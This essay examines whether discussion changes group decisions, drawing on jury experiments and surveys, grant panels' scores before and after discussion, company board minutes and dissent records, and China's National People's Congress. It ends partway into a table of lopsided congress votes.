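Experiments can change what jurors say while keeping the initial split the same. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which mock juries started with two-thirds majorities. In some juries, two members of the majority argued for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict rather than the initial split. This suggests that majorities usually win because they have more arguments to offer, which is also one of the main explanations of group polarization.

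Procedure can also affect the outcome. In another experiment, Kameda and Sugimori created six-person mock juries that were split four to two and had to decide on a death sentence. Half of these juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person. Juries that met as a whole usually chose death, while those that first met in threes never did, and most of them deadlocked. A scheme based only on the initial split would predict the same result for both.

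Voting order had a smaller effect, much as speaking order did in the simulations. Evenly divided mock juries acquitted 75% of the time when the members who favoured acquittal voted first, compared with 61% when those who favoured conviction voted first.

The majority's influence comes only partly from arguments. Tanford and Penrod studied mock juries that considered three charges. They found that what jurors said helped predict the verdicts even after allowing for the initial split, but mostly on the first charge. Devine and colleagues take this to mean that discussion matters early and that pressure from the majority matters more later.

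*Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) looks for signs of such pressure in court records. It compares several models with data on juries' final votes and deliberation times. In the model that fits best, jurors tend to adopt the majority's opinion, but the longer they have held their current opinion, the less likely they are to change it. The records don't include the jurors' arguments, so they don't distinguish jurors who were persuaded by good reasons from those who joined the majority because they wanted to go home.

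### Votes that change while opinions do not

Waters and Hans used a question from the National Center's survey to look for jurors who had given way without being convinced. After the trial, each juror was asked what the verdict would have been "if it were entirely up to you as a one-person jury". Of 3,497 jurors, 351 gave an answer that differed from their jury's main position. (The article's abstract gives the share as over a third of jurors, but its table shows about 10%.) Because these jurors were spread across many trials, 38% of juries contained at least one. That figure rises to 46% or 54% under other ways of comparing jurors' private verdicts with jury verdicts.

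| Juror's private verdict | Majority's position | Jurors | Went along | Held out and hung the jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | Guilty | 167 | 108 | 59 |
| Guilty | Not guilty | 184 | 161 | 23 |

About three-quarters of the dissenters went along with the majority. A researcher who had only the votes would see complete agreement in their juries and might conclude that discussion had persuaded everyone. If a juror privately favoured acquittal throughout but switched their vote to guilty, the distance between their private rankings is 0, although the distance between their first and last votes is 1.

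Jurors who wanted to acquit were almost three times as likely to hold out as those who wanted to convict (35% against 12.5%). Jurors also seem more likely to hold out when others dissent with them. Half of the hung juries had three or more dissenters, whereas in juries that reached a verdict, a dissenter was most often alone. Kalven and Zeisel had similarly noticed that juries that hung with only one or two holdouts had usually been more evenly divided at the start.

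Waters and Hans acknowledge that the survey question is ambiguous. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before they heard the others. Over 40% of the dissenters who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberations, so some may have been persuaded. Other jurors may have said what they would have done if they were not bound by the judge's instructions. Dissenters were more likely than other jurors to consider the legally correct outcome unfair. A juror who thinks a law is too harsh but votes to convict because the evidence proves the offence has not necessarily given in to the group.

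Even with these doubts, the results weaken the claim that deliberation does nothing. If jurors give way without being convinced, discussion has still helped turn a hung jury into a conviction or an acquittal. But it has done so through pressure or a sense that a jury ought to agree, rather than by improving anyone's understanding of the evidence.

### Why a unanimity rule can discourage candour

Game theorists ask what jurors will say if they care about the verdict and think ahead. In their models, each juror has some private information, such as a detail the others missed. The voting rule then affects both how jurors vote and what they reveal.

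Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara form a jury and initially think that guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each has noticed one clue, which points in the right direction 80% of the time. If two clues point to guilt and one to innocence, the probability of guilt is 80%. If all three point to guilt, it is about 98%. Anna is willing to convict if the probability is above 70%, while Ben and Clara require 90%. Conviction needs all three votes.

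Anna's clue points to innocence. If the jurors vote without talking, her vote matters only if both of the others vote guilty. If she expects them to follow their own clues, both of those clues must then point to guilt, which makes the probability of guilt 80%. She therefore votes guilty, against her own clue. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that this reasoning can make a jury that must be unanimous more likely to convict an innocent person than one that decides by majority.

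An honest discussion would solve the problem by revealing all three clues, but Anna has a reason to lie. Suppose her clue points to innocence and the other two point to guilt. If she reveals hers, Ben and Clara will put the probability of guilt at 80% and acquit, although she would prefer to convict. If she says that hers also points to guilt, they will put the probability at 98% and convict. The lie is safe for her because she can still vote to block a conviction if the discussion shows that the other clues point to innocence. Once Ben and Clara realise this, they have no reason to believe her when she says that her clue points to guilt, even if it does.

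Now suppose that two votes are enough to convict and that Anna doesn't know how strict the others are. Ben and Clara might be willing to convict at 60%. If Ben's clue points to innocence and Clara's to guilt, the true probability of guilt is 20%. But if Anna lies, the others will put it at 80% and convict, and she can't stop them. Under majority rule, exaggerating can lead to a verdict Anna doesn't want, so she has a reason to be honest.

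In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general version of this result. Under unanimity, jurors can be relied on to share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they would all want the same verdict whatever the evidence. Under majority rule, uncertainty about one another's preferences can make full honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

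### When the voting rule stops mattering

Gerardi and Yariv (2007) show in *Deliberative Voting* that if rational jurors can communicate freely before they vote, they can reach the same set of outcomes under every voting rule except unanimity. Suppose the jurors settle on a verdict during discussion and then all vote for it. Whether conviction needs seven, eight or ten votes out of twelve, no single juror can change the result by voting differently, so none has a reason to depart from the plan.

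Unanimity is the exception because a single juror can always block the verdict. According to this argument, jurors under the other rules decide during discussion and the vote is a formality, which is the opposite of Kalven and Zeisel's account.

The theorem describes possible outcomes and does not predict which one a particular jury will reach. Some of these outcomes are absurd, such as every juror voting guilty regardless of the evidence because each expects the others to do so. Juries with different voting rules could also settle on different outcomes from the same set.

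*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested these ideas in the laboratory. Each group member received a private clue about which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, and then voted. In some groups everyone wanted the right answer, while in others members had conflicting interests. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, with or without a discussion first.

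Without discussion, the voting rules produced significantly different results, in line with the theory. With discussion, the differences were much smaller, and groups made better decisions under every rule. Participants generally sent their messages to the whole group and revealed their clues truthfully, and the messages were a good predictor of the group's decision. People were more honest than the theory of strategic communication predicts. Because the experiment compares groups that talked with groups that did not, it provides much stronger evidence than first ballots can that talk changes decisions.

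In the experiment, however, it was unusually clear how talking could help. Each participant held a separate clue of known reliability, the colour of a ball, so a group that didn't talk lost information that any member could have passed on in a few words. Jurors have all seen the same witnesses, and their disagreements are often about whom to believe or how much doubt is reasonable, which they can't settle by sharing a clue of that kind.

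Voting rules may also affect real juries in ways the experiment leaves out. A jury that needs only ten votes can stop talking as soon as ten members agree, and Hans and colleagues report that juries with majority rules examine the evidence less thoroughly. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) used real civil jury deliberations to question the trend away from unanimity. A unanimity rule may give jurors like Anna a reason to exaggerate, but it also obliges the majority to keep listening to them.

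## Grant panels that score proposals before and after discussion

Grant panels keep better records of members' views before discussion than juries do. Some members score each research proposal before the meeting, the whole panel scores it after discussion, and the final scores help decide which proposals are funded.

### How a panel reaches its scores

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, an official assigns each application to about three members of a panel. These reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores, where lower is better. The panel has usually discussed only the half of the applications with the better preliminary scores.

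At the meeting, the assigned reviewers state their scores and summarise their critiques, then the chair opens the discussion to everyone. Afterwards the assigned reviewers restate their scores, with any changes, and the other members score privately. The final score is the average across the panel. NIH's institutes use it to help decide what to fund, so in practice applications with scores beyond a certain point, the funding line, rarely succeed.

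Other funders set fewer rules for the discussion. European Research Council panels interview the remaining applicants and then rank the best proposals, but according to *Homophily in grant evaluations*, the council does not prescribe how panels arrive at the ranking.

### One swap at the funding line

Suppose a panel can fund three of ten proposals, and its members' preliminary scores rank them alphabetically from A to J. The table shows three possible rankings after discussion.

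| Ranking after discussion | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B D C E F G H I J | 1 | 0.96 | A, B, D |
| B A C D F E H G J I | 4 | 0.82 | A, B, C |
| C B A J I H G F E D | 24 | −0.07 | A, B, C |

In the top row, C loses its grant after swapping places with one neighbour, although the two rankings are almost identical. In the bottom row, the discussion reverses the order within both the funded and the unfunded groups, but the same three proposals are funded. Ten proposals make 45 pairs, of which only 21 contain one funded and one unfunded proposal. The list of funded proposals changes only if the panel reverses the order of at least one of those 21 pairs.

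The share of proposals that cross the funding line can also understate the effect. If a share c of proposals cross it, half in each direction, and the panel funds a share f, then c/(2f) of the grants go to different proposals. For example, when 10% of proposals cross and the panel funds 20%, a quarter of the grants go to different proposals.

### How far scores move

Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, tested a common impression that discussion has little practical effect. They used 1,395 discussed applications from 61 randomly selected NIH panels in a 2009 review round, when scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. The average score hardly changed, going from 1.76 to 1.80, and the correlation between preliminary and final scores was 0.78. (This is an ordinary correlation of scores, not a rank correlation.)

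The scores of individual applications moved much more than the average score did. About 45% improved, 51% got worse and only 4% stayed the same. One score went from 2.60 to 1.43, and another went from 1.70 to 2.90.

Martin and colleagues also sorted the scores into four bands. In the best and worst bands, 85% and 87% of applications had both scores in the same band. In the two middle bands, which ran from about the 12th to the 25th percentile, only 37% and 34% did. These bands are narrow, so a small change in score can move an application out of them, but many reviewers assume that the funding line falls there.

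The article concludes that discussion had an important practical effect on about 13% of applications. This figure covers applications whose scores moved by at least 0.15 and ended at 1.75 or better, whether or not they crossed a funding line. An application that went from 1.20 to 1.40 would be included even if both scores were good enough for a grant, but one that worsened from 1.58 to 1.62 and lost its grant would not.

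The correlation gives a rough idea of how many decisions might change. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and NIH funds a fifth of all applications, or two-fifths of those the panels discuss. With a correlation of 0.78, about a quarter of the grants would go to applications that the preliminary scores would not have chosen.

Some of this movement may not be due to persuasion. The preliminary score averages the judgments of three assigned reviewers, while the final score averages those of a panel that usually had 20 to 35 members. The other members may simply have disagreed with the three. NIH did not record the assigned reviewers' revised scores, so Martin and colleagues could not check how many had changed their minds.

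*A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) compared 260 scores from face-to-face panels with 212 from panels that met by teleconference. Discussion had a small average effect in both formats, but at least 10% of applications moved across a potential funding line. Scores often got worse after discussion, and they moved somewhat less in teleconferences. Longer discussions did not noticeably increase the changes. The comparison was not randomized, because the face-to-face meetings took place in 2009 and 2010 and the teleconferences in 2011 and 2012, according to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*.

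The Canadian Institutes of Health Research paper *Establishing a Threshold for Application Inclusion in Peer Review Committee (PRC) Discussions* compares preliminary rankings with funding decisions in ten of the agency's competitions between 2010 and 2015. About 16% of the funded applications had ranked outside the top fifth before the committees met, but only 1% had ranked in the bottom half.

CIHR's *Establishing a Threshold for Inclusion in PRC Discussions* gives figures by competition, which allow a closer estimate. One competition in 2010 had 2,230 applications, and the published percentages imply that 390 succeeded. Of these, 87 had ranked outside the top fifth before the meetings. If CIHR had simply funded the 390 applications with the best preliminary ranks, 87 others would have received those grants. At least 8% of applications therefore moved across the funding cutoff, and at least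 22% of the grants went to applications that the preliminary ranking would have excluded.

CIHR used these figures to consider which applications its committees could safely leave undiscussed. NIH recently cut the share of applications that its panels discuss from about 50% to about 33% to clear a backlog, according to its *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026). Applications in the middle third get no final score, but staff can still recommend them for funding. In the Canadian competitions, a cut-off at the top third would have excluded 2% to 5% of the applications that eventually succeeded.

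### Would the scores have changed anyway?

None of these studies has a control group of panels that scored twice without talking. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a telescope in Chile, provides a rough substitute. It awards observing time instead of money, and until 2019 its panels scored proposals before and after meeting in person. In 2021 it began to replace the panels by having each applicant's team review ten other proposals. These reviewers can read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they never discuss the proposals.

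Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compare the two systems using more than 20,000 proposals. They estimate from the panels' scores that 31% of the proposals in the top 15% before discussion would have fallen out of it afterwards. When reviewers only read one another's comments, the figure was 6.3%. This suggests the meetings caused much of the reshuffling. But panel members had to score the discussed proposals again, while reviewers under the new system could leave their rankings unchanged. Under that system, 93.5% of individual ranks stayed the same.

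### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Discussion brings the rankings of members of the same panel closer together. Before discussion, two members of an ALMA panel put a pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, they agreed 63–71% of the time. Kendall's tau rose from about 0.13 to between 0.26 and 0.42. Even after discussion, a proposal that one member placed in the top tenth had an 18% chance of being in another member's bottom half.

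Members of one panel could agree because they have recognized a proposal's merits or because they have settled on a view that another panel would not share. Researchers need several panels to judge the same proposals to tell which explanation is right.

For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four panels that followed NIH procedure. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications, and each discussed the better-scoring half of those assigned to it. The table gives the assigned reviewers' average scores before and after discussion, on NIH's newer scale from 1 (best) to 9. The panels are in the same order both times. The applicants' names are pseudonyms.

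| Application | Panels that discussed it | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | 4 | 2.7, 3.0, 2.7, 3.3 | 4.0, 3.7, 2.7, 4.3 |
| Henry | 4 | 2.7, 2.7, 3.3, 2.3 | 5.0, 3.0, 3.7, 3.3 |
| Abel | 3 | 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 | 2.0, 2.7, 5.0 |
| Molloy | 2 | 3.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 3.0 |

Two panels gave the Molloy proposal the same average score before discussion, but their final averages were two points apart. In one panel, the three reviewers each announced a final score of 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns for such a good score, and all three promptly changed to a worse score of 5.

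Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.55 for the assigned reviewers' final scores, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10. For the final scores of whole panels, alpha was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion makes members of the same panel agree more and different panels agree less.

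The evidence that panels agree less with each other after discussion is weaker than it looks, because the starting figure of 0.23 includes applications that the panels did not discuss. For discussed applications alone, a note in the article gives a starting figure of −0.01, so agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after discussion.

The article's other test has a similar problem. For applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages widened from 0.71 to 1.31. But panels discussed only applications with good preliminary scores, all between 2.0 and 3.3, so the preliminary gap could not have exceeded 1.3. This selection also helps explain why scores got worse in 26 of the 41 discussions and improved in only four. Some applications had good preliminary scores partly by luck, and more careful scoring would tend to make those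 scores worse.

The experiment shows that agreement within a panel can rise a great deal without any gain in agreement between panels. Some of the rise comes from the rules, because NIH expects members to score within the range of the assigned reviewers' final scores or announce that they are going outside it. If all three reviewers give a 3, a member who privately thinks the application deserves a 5 has to announce a score outside the range or give a 3. The applications were also unusually similar in quality, since NIH had funded all of them, either at the first attempt or after revision. That makes it harder for any two panels to rank them in the same order.

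An earlier Finnish experiment reached a similar conclusion with a more varied set of applications. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reports that the two panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. Agreement between individual reviewers was poor to begin with, at about 0.23, as *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports.

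Averaging more independent scores is another way to make the results more consistent. If the agreement between two reviewers is a correlation r, and reviewers' errors are unrelated, then the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers will correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23, this gives 0.47 for groups of three and 0.75 for groups of ten. A funder that wants decisions a second panel would also reach might therefore do better to collect more reviews than to hold a meeting. Extra reviews and meetings both offer less benefit where reviewers already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European fellowships and training grants even before they met.

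### What a good discussion could add

Defenders of panels would object that consistency is not the main purpose of a meeting. For example, three reviewers might admire a proposed drug trial until a statistician on their panel points out that it has far too few patients to detect any effect. The panel would rightly lower its score, while a second panel without a statistician would keep its score high. The panels now agree less because one of them corrected a mistake, so low agreement does not prove that the discussion was useless. Conversely, two panels could agree perfectly because they share a prejudice against unusual ideas.

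The statistician also illustrates why funders want all members to score. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* explains that discussion is meant to draw on the whole panel's expertise, not only that of the two or three people the funder assigned to read the proposal. The other members depend on the discussion to learn what is in the proposal. If the assigned reviewers describe it badly, twenty more members will repeat the error in their scores and give it more apparent authority.

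Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, adds that a meeting can improve reviews before it begins. Panel members care about their reputations, so, like the Bloomfield jurors, they may take more care when they expect to defend their views. At the meeting, they can pool and check their assessments. If Oxley is right, comparing scores before and after discussion understates the meeting's value, because expecting the meeting has already improved the earlier scores. Oxley describes the analysis as exploratory and thinks the benefits depend on the task.

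The telescope data offer limited support for the idea. Reviewers who knew they would never meet agreed with one another as much as panel members had before their meetings, in 56–57% of pairs. But careful readers can disagree, so agreement is a weak measure of how carefully either group read. Carpenter and Corvillón report that fellow reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews under the new system as low quality, and they point out that the system has no chair or colleagues to notice a careless review.

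It is harder to establish whether discussion leads funders to choose better research. One analysis of 130,000 NIH grants found that those with better scores produced more citations and patents. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a reanalysis that found this held mainly for the top 2% of scores. Among the rest of the top fifth, where funding lines usually fall, scores predicted almost nothing. Panels gave these scores after discussion, so discussion had not enabled them to tell such applications apart. The preliminary scores might have predicted even less, but a study would need to compare both sets of scores with later results to find out.

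To test directly whether discussion corrects errors, researchers could plant a serious flaw in some proposals and give them to many panels. Half of the panels would discuss the proposals, and the other half would only exchange written critiques. If discussion corrects errors, the panels that talk should mark down the flawed proposals more often. If it only produces agreement, their members' scores should converge just as much on the flawed proposals as on the others, but without consistently falling.

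## Company boards in the minutes of their meetings

Grant panels compare many proposals, but a company's board of directors, which oversees the managers on behalf of the shareholders, usually has only one to accept or reject. Boards nearly always accept, so critics often accuse them of approving whatever management wants. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most boards keep their discussions private.

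### Eleven companies in Israel

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings over one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and record what each person said.

Schwartz-Ziv divided the 4,758 pages into 2,459 items, of which 1,422 ended in a decision and 1,037 were updates from management. For each decision, the coding shows whether the result matched the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all, and whether any director opposed it or abstained. For every item, it shows whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative. A minor initiative was a small change to a proposal or a modest request, such as asking the chief executive to write to the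 regulator. In a major initiative, the board helped work out what the company should do. For example, one board asked to approve the rules on company cars spent two meetings comparing them with other firms' rules and wrote a new policy.

| Subject | Items | Board asked for information | Board took an initiative | Decisions | Opposed the chief executive, at least partly | Vote not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
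| Audit and contracts | 685 | 18% | 12% | 354 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Business | 587 | 11% | 7% | 192 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Finance | 363 | 13% | 10% | 221 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Formal matters | 361 | 0% | 1% | 347 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Personnel and benefits | 463 | 9% | 14% | 308 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| All | 2,459 | 11% | 9% | 1,422 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

(The paper's abstract says that boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, but that is the average share of split votes per company.)

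Boards opposed management, at least in part, on about 35 decisions. About a quarter of all decisions were formal matters, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, but even without these, boards opposed management on only about 3% of decisions. Management offered the board more than one option in about 1% of decisions. Split votes were concentrated in some companies. In one, 18.8% of votes were not unanimous, compared with 1.2% in the median company.

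The boards took an initiative on about 230 items, so votes against management were a small part of what they did. At 63% of meetings, the board opposed the chief executive, asked for information or took an initiative at least once. The average meeting covered six items, though, and boards did one of these things on only 19% of items. Much of that was asking for information, which they did not always receive.

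Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach compare these results with two families of theories. In the first, directors help run the company by choosing among projects, and in the second, they watch the chief executive and decide whether to replace him or her. The minutes mostly fit the second, since about two-thirds of the items concerned supervisory subjects such as audits, contracts and pay. But the directors did more than watch, so Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call them "active monitors".

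Because the minutes were confidential, only one person coded them, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed about what counts as an initiative. The minutes also leave out whatever directors and managers said to each other between meetings.

### Directors who vote no in China

Companies in the United States do not have to publish directors' votes, but since 2004 they have had to disclose more about why directors resign, according to the University of Alabama's *Boardroom Brawls*. Since the same year, China has required listed companies to publish the votes of independent directors, who have no significant business ties to the company. These companies must also name the directors who dissent and give their reasons.

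Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, found 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. On 597 of these, only one director did so. They estimate that such dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented, and most of those did so once.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so the proposal's quality cannot explain who dissented. Younger directors were more likely to dissent, as were those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards. Lawyers' odds of dissenting were nearly twice those of directors from miscellaneous professions. Heads of other companies were the least likely to dissent, and directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as having worked for the same employer,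 also dissented less.

Independent directors in China can serve two three-year terms at a company, and management has considerable influence over whether they get the second. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal.

Directors had some reason to be cautious about dissenting. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of their colleagues, and 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the others. Some dissenters may have left in disgust, but they were not simply retiring from board work, because they gave up seats at other companies no faster than their colleagues there did.

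Dissent also had rewards. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had not dissented, though the gain was clear only among directors who were not yet well known. When regulators punished a company, they penalised 44% of its independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that having dissented lowered this risk to about 31%, but the estimate is only weakly significant.

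Boards still passed 92% of the contested proposals. But share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market around the announcement of the dissent, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. Jiang and colleagues therefore see dissent mainly as a way of informing outsiders about a company, since it seldom changes what the company does.

### A director who fears removal

In *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, Warther (1998) offers an explanation of why directors with doubts might still vote with management. In the model, a board made up of the chief executive and two outside directors votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive always votes to stay, so dismissal requires the votes of both outside directors.

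Suppose Anna and Ben are the outside directors. Each has noticed something about the chief executive's performance, but neither knows what the other has noticed. If Anna votes for dismissal and Ben does not, the chief executive stays and can push Anna off the board. If she votes to keep the chief executive, she keeps her seat but may leave a poor manager in charge.

Let q be the probability that Ben votes for dismissal, v the value to Anna of replacing the chief executive if he does, and c the cost to her of losing her seat. In this simplified version, she votes for dismissal only if

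qv > (1 − q)c.

If v and c are equal, Anna will vote to replace the chief executive only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to join her. If her seat is worth three times as much to her as a better chief executive, she must be more than 75% sure that he will. Strong evidence makes her more willing to replace the chief executive and makes it more likely that Ben has noticed something too. With weaker evidence, both may privately want the chief executive to go but vote for the chief executive to stay.

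In *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extend this reasoning to boards of any size. The problem gets worse as the board grows, because each director has to guess what more people will do. A public sign of failure, such as a collapse in profits, makes it easier to act, because each director knows all the others have seen it.

### Pressure that makes directors talk

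Anna and Ben could solve their problem by talking to each other beforehand. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) assumes that directors can do this, but only with effort. A director who wants to convince colleagues that a takeover is overpriced has to study the valuation, prepare the case and find time to present it.

In the model, each of N directors knows one fact that bears on a decision, such as how much to pay for another company. The decision takes place in two stages:

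1. Each director chooses whether to pay a cost, c, to explain their fact to the others. Those who pay are fully understood and believed.
2. Each director then takes a position, and the board is equally likely to adopt any of these positions. Directors want the right decision, but they also dislike standing apart from their colleagues. The strength of this dislike is r.

At the second stage, everyone makes full use of the facts that directors have shared. A director who has kept a fact private gives it a weight of only

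w = 1/(1 + Nr),

because relying on it would mean standing apart. With five directors and r = 1, the weight is one-sixth. If there were no first stage, pressure to conform would therefore do nothing but harm.

The first stage changes this. Directors know that they will largely ignore their own private information when they vote, so they have more reason to share it. Let x be the amount by which a director's fact should move the decision, up or down. The director speaks if the size of x is greater than

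√(c / (1 − w/N)).

More pressure to conform means a smaller w and a lower threshold, so directors share facts they would otherwise withhold. Malenko proves that the company does best with at least some of this pressure, unless talking is too burdensome.

Malenko illustrates this with a merger that the chief executive supports. In a secret ballot, a director who knows something bad about the merger can vote against it without having to argue. The others vote in favour, and the merger goes ahead. In an open ballot, the same director risks being the only one to oppose the chief executive, so has a strong reason to call the others before the meeting and win them over.

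Under this formula, pressure to conform appears to have a modest effect on talk. A director's main reason to speak is to inform the other N − 1 members, and that reason exists even without the pressure. Going from no pressure to unlimited pressure lowers the threshold by 18% on a board of three, but by only 6% on a board of eight. The effect could be larger under other assumptions about how a board combines its members' positions.

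The argument also depends on directors being able to talk easily without the chief executive. Since 2003, the main American stock exchanges have required outside directors to meet regularly without management. Malenko notes that the directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hardly communicated outside board meetings. Directors on such a board face pressure to conform but don't have the conversations that might make up for it.

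### What would tell the models apart

Both models predict that most votes will be unanimous, so researchers have to look at what happens before the vote to tell them apart. Warther's model predicts that doubtful directors will keep quiet and that those with less to lose will dissent more. Malenko's predicts that directors will confer more before open ballots than before secret ones, and that those who have heard the same objection will vote the same way.

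The Chinese evidence supports Warther's assumption that directors can lose their seats for dissenting, and second-term directors, who can't be reappointed, dissent more. The many lone dissenters seem to count against Malenko, since the directors in her model would have warned their colleagues first. But if a warning persuades enough colleagues, management may withdraw the proposal. The voting records would then include only the cases where the warning failed.

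The Israeli minutes don't fit either model well. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, even though the chief executive attended nearly every meeting. In Warther's model, they would have hidden their doubts. They may have felt safer than most directors because government ministers appointed them and in practice ignored performance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But when the discussion ended without full agreement, the minority often voted with the majority, like the jurors who changed their votes without changing their minds. This should not happen in Malenko's model, because a director who has explained a fact has convinced everyone.

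A company could help settle the question by choosing at random which proposals its board decides by secret ballot. Researchers would also need each director's private view before and after the discussion, and a record of who had called whom.

### Supervision before the vote, or none

A unanimous vote may mean that directors influenced the proposal before the meeting. Managers who expect the board to reject a proposal can change it or hold it back, a response known as anticipation. Some indirect evidence of this comes from China. First-term directors dissent less than second-term directors when both vote on the same proposal, but across different companies and proposals the difference disappears. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers avoid putting bad proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. Differences between the companies could also explain the pattern, and nobody has a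 list of the proposals that managers dropped.

Alternatively, the directors may approve without supervising anything. The Israeli minutes contain examples of both. The boards of two large companies each approved a costly early-retirement plan, and both votes count as full agreement with management. One board approved its plan almost at once, after the chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included. The other received detailed costs, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting.

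In another pair of companies, both boards thought the annual budget was much too high. One board made its chief executive prepare a smaller one. The other board's chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. Because this board had examined the budget and objected to it, its approval showed a lack of courage more than a lack of attention.

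The evidence that boards actually supervise managers is weakest on business strategy. Boards opposed the chief executive on only two of 192 business decisions, and on two-thirds of business items they received an update without deciding anything. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Managers may have taken the directors' likely objections into account, but there is no sign of it in the minutes here.

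Boards took an initiative on 25 of the 68 items about appointing or dismissing executives, a far higher rate than on most other subjects. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that looked voluntary. One of these chief executives was good at starting projects but bad at daily operations, and stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. The directors took many months to agree that the company needed someone else. Several of them then told the chief executive, who found a job at another firm. The company thanked the chief executive for their contribution and announced that they had accepted a new position.

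## China's National People's Congress

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has approved every bill, budget and nomination on its agenda. Many observers therefore call it a rubber stamp for the Communist Party, a similar charge to the one company boards face. But the process before the final vote can take years, and researchers have looked for the congress's influence there.

### A large congress and a small committee

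The congress has wide powers on paper. It can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass the most important laws, and approve the budget and the national development plans, according to the *FAQs* on NPC Observer, a website run by Yale legal scholar Changhao Wei. The current congress began its five-year term with 2,977 delegates, more than a third of them Party or government officials. They meet once a year, usually in March, for up to about ten days. They divide into 35 delegations, according to China Daily's *How is the National People's Congress session convened?* (2026), so each has about 85 people on average.

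Most lawmaking takes place in the Standing Committee, which has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. In 2025 it sat for 24 days, while the full congress met for a week (Changhao Wei, 2025, *Year in Review*). The committee normally reviews a bill at three sessions before voting. Between sessions, its staff collect comments from ministries, experts and the public, and a committee of delegates revises the draft. The process usually takes about ten months.

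Bills that need the full congress's approval go through the Standing Committee first. For example, work on a new environmental code began in November 2023. The committee reviewed the draft three times in 2025, and the congress adopted it in March 2026, according to China Daily's *Environmental code unveiled* (2026). Delegates can still get limited changes to a bill during the congress's session.

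### What the Party settles first

According to WilmerHale's *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), senior Party leaders have largely determined the policy agenda by the time delegates arrive in Beijing. They have also chosen who will fill the top offices. As early as the spring of 2022, the Party began selecting the state leaders who would take office in March 2023 (The Diplomat, 2023). It consulted senior members, investigated possible candidates and put its choice for premier, Li Qiang, to its Central Committee in February 2023, a month before the congress voted.

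The Party also requires the Standing Committee to seek instructions from Party leaders on major issues in lawmaking. A small group of senior officials within the committee decides when a bill comes to a vote, so it can hold back a bill that might fail.

The Party also influences who becomes a delegate. Provincial congresses elect most delegates, but the central leadership decides on some of the seats. Provincial authorities select the other candidates for political loyalty as well as ability, Wei says in Table.Briefings' *The People's Congress has never rejected anything* (2025).

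### Lopsided votes

The table shows some of the congress's votes. The percentages include delegates who were present but did not vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gorges Dam, 1992 | 1,767 | 177 | 664 | 67.1% |
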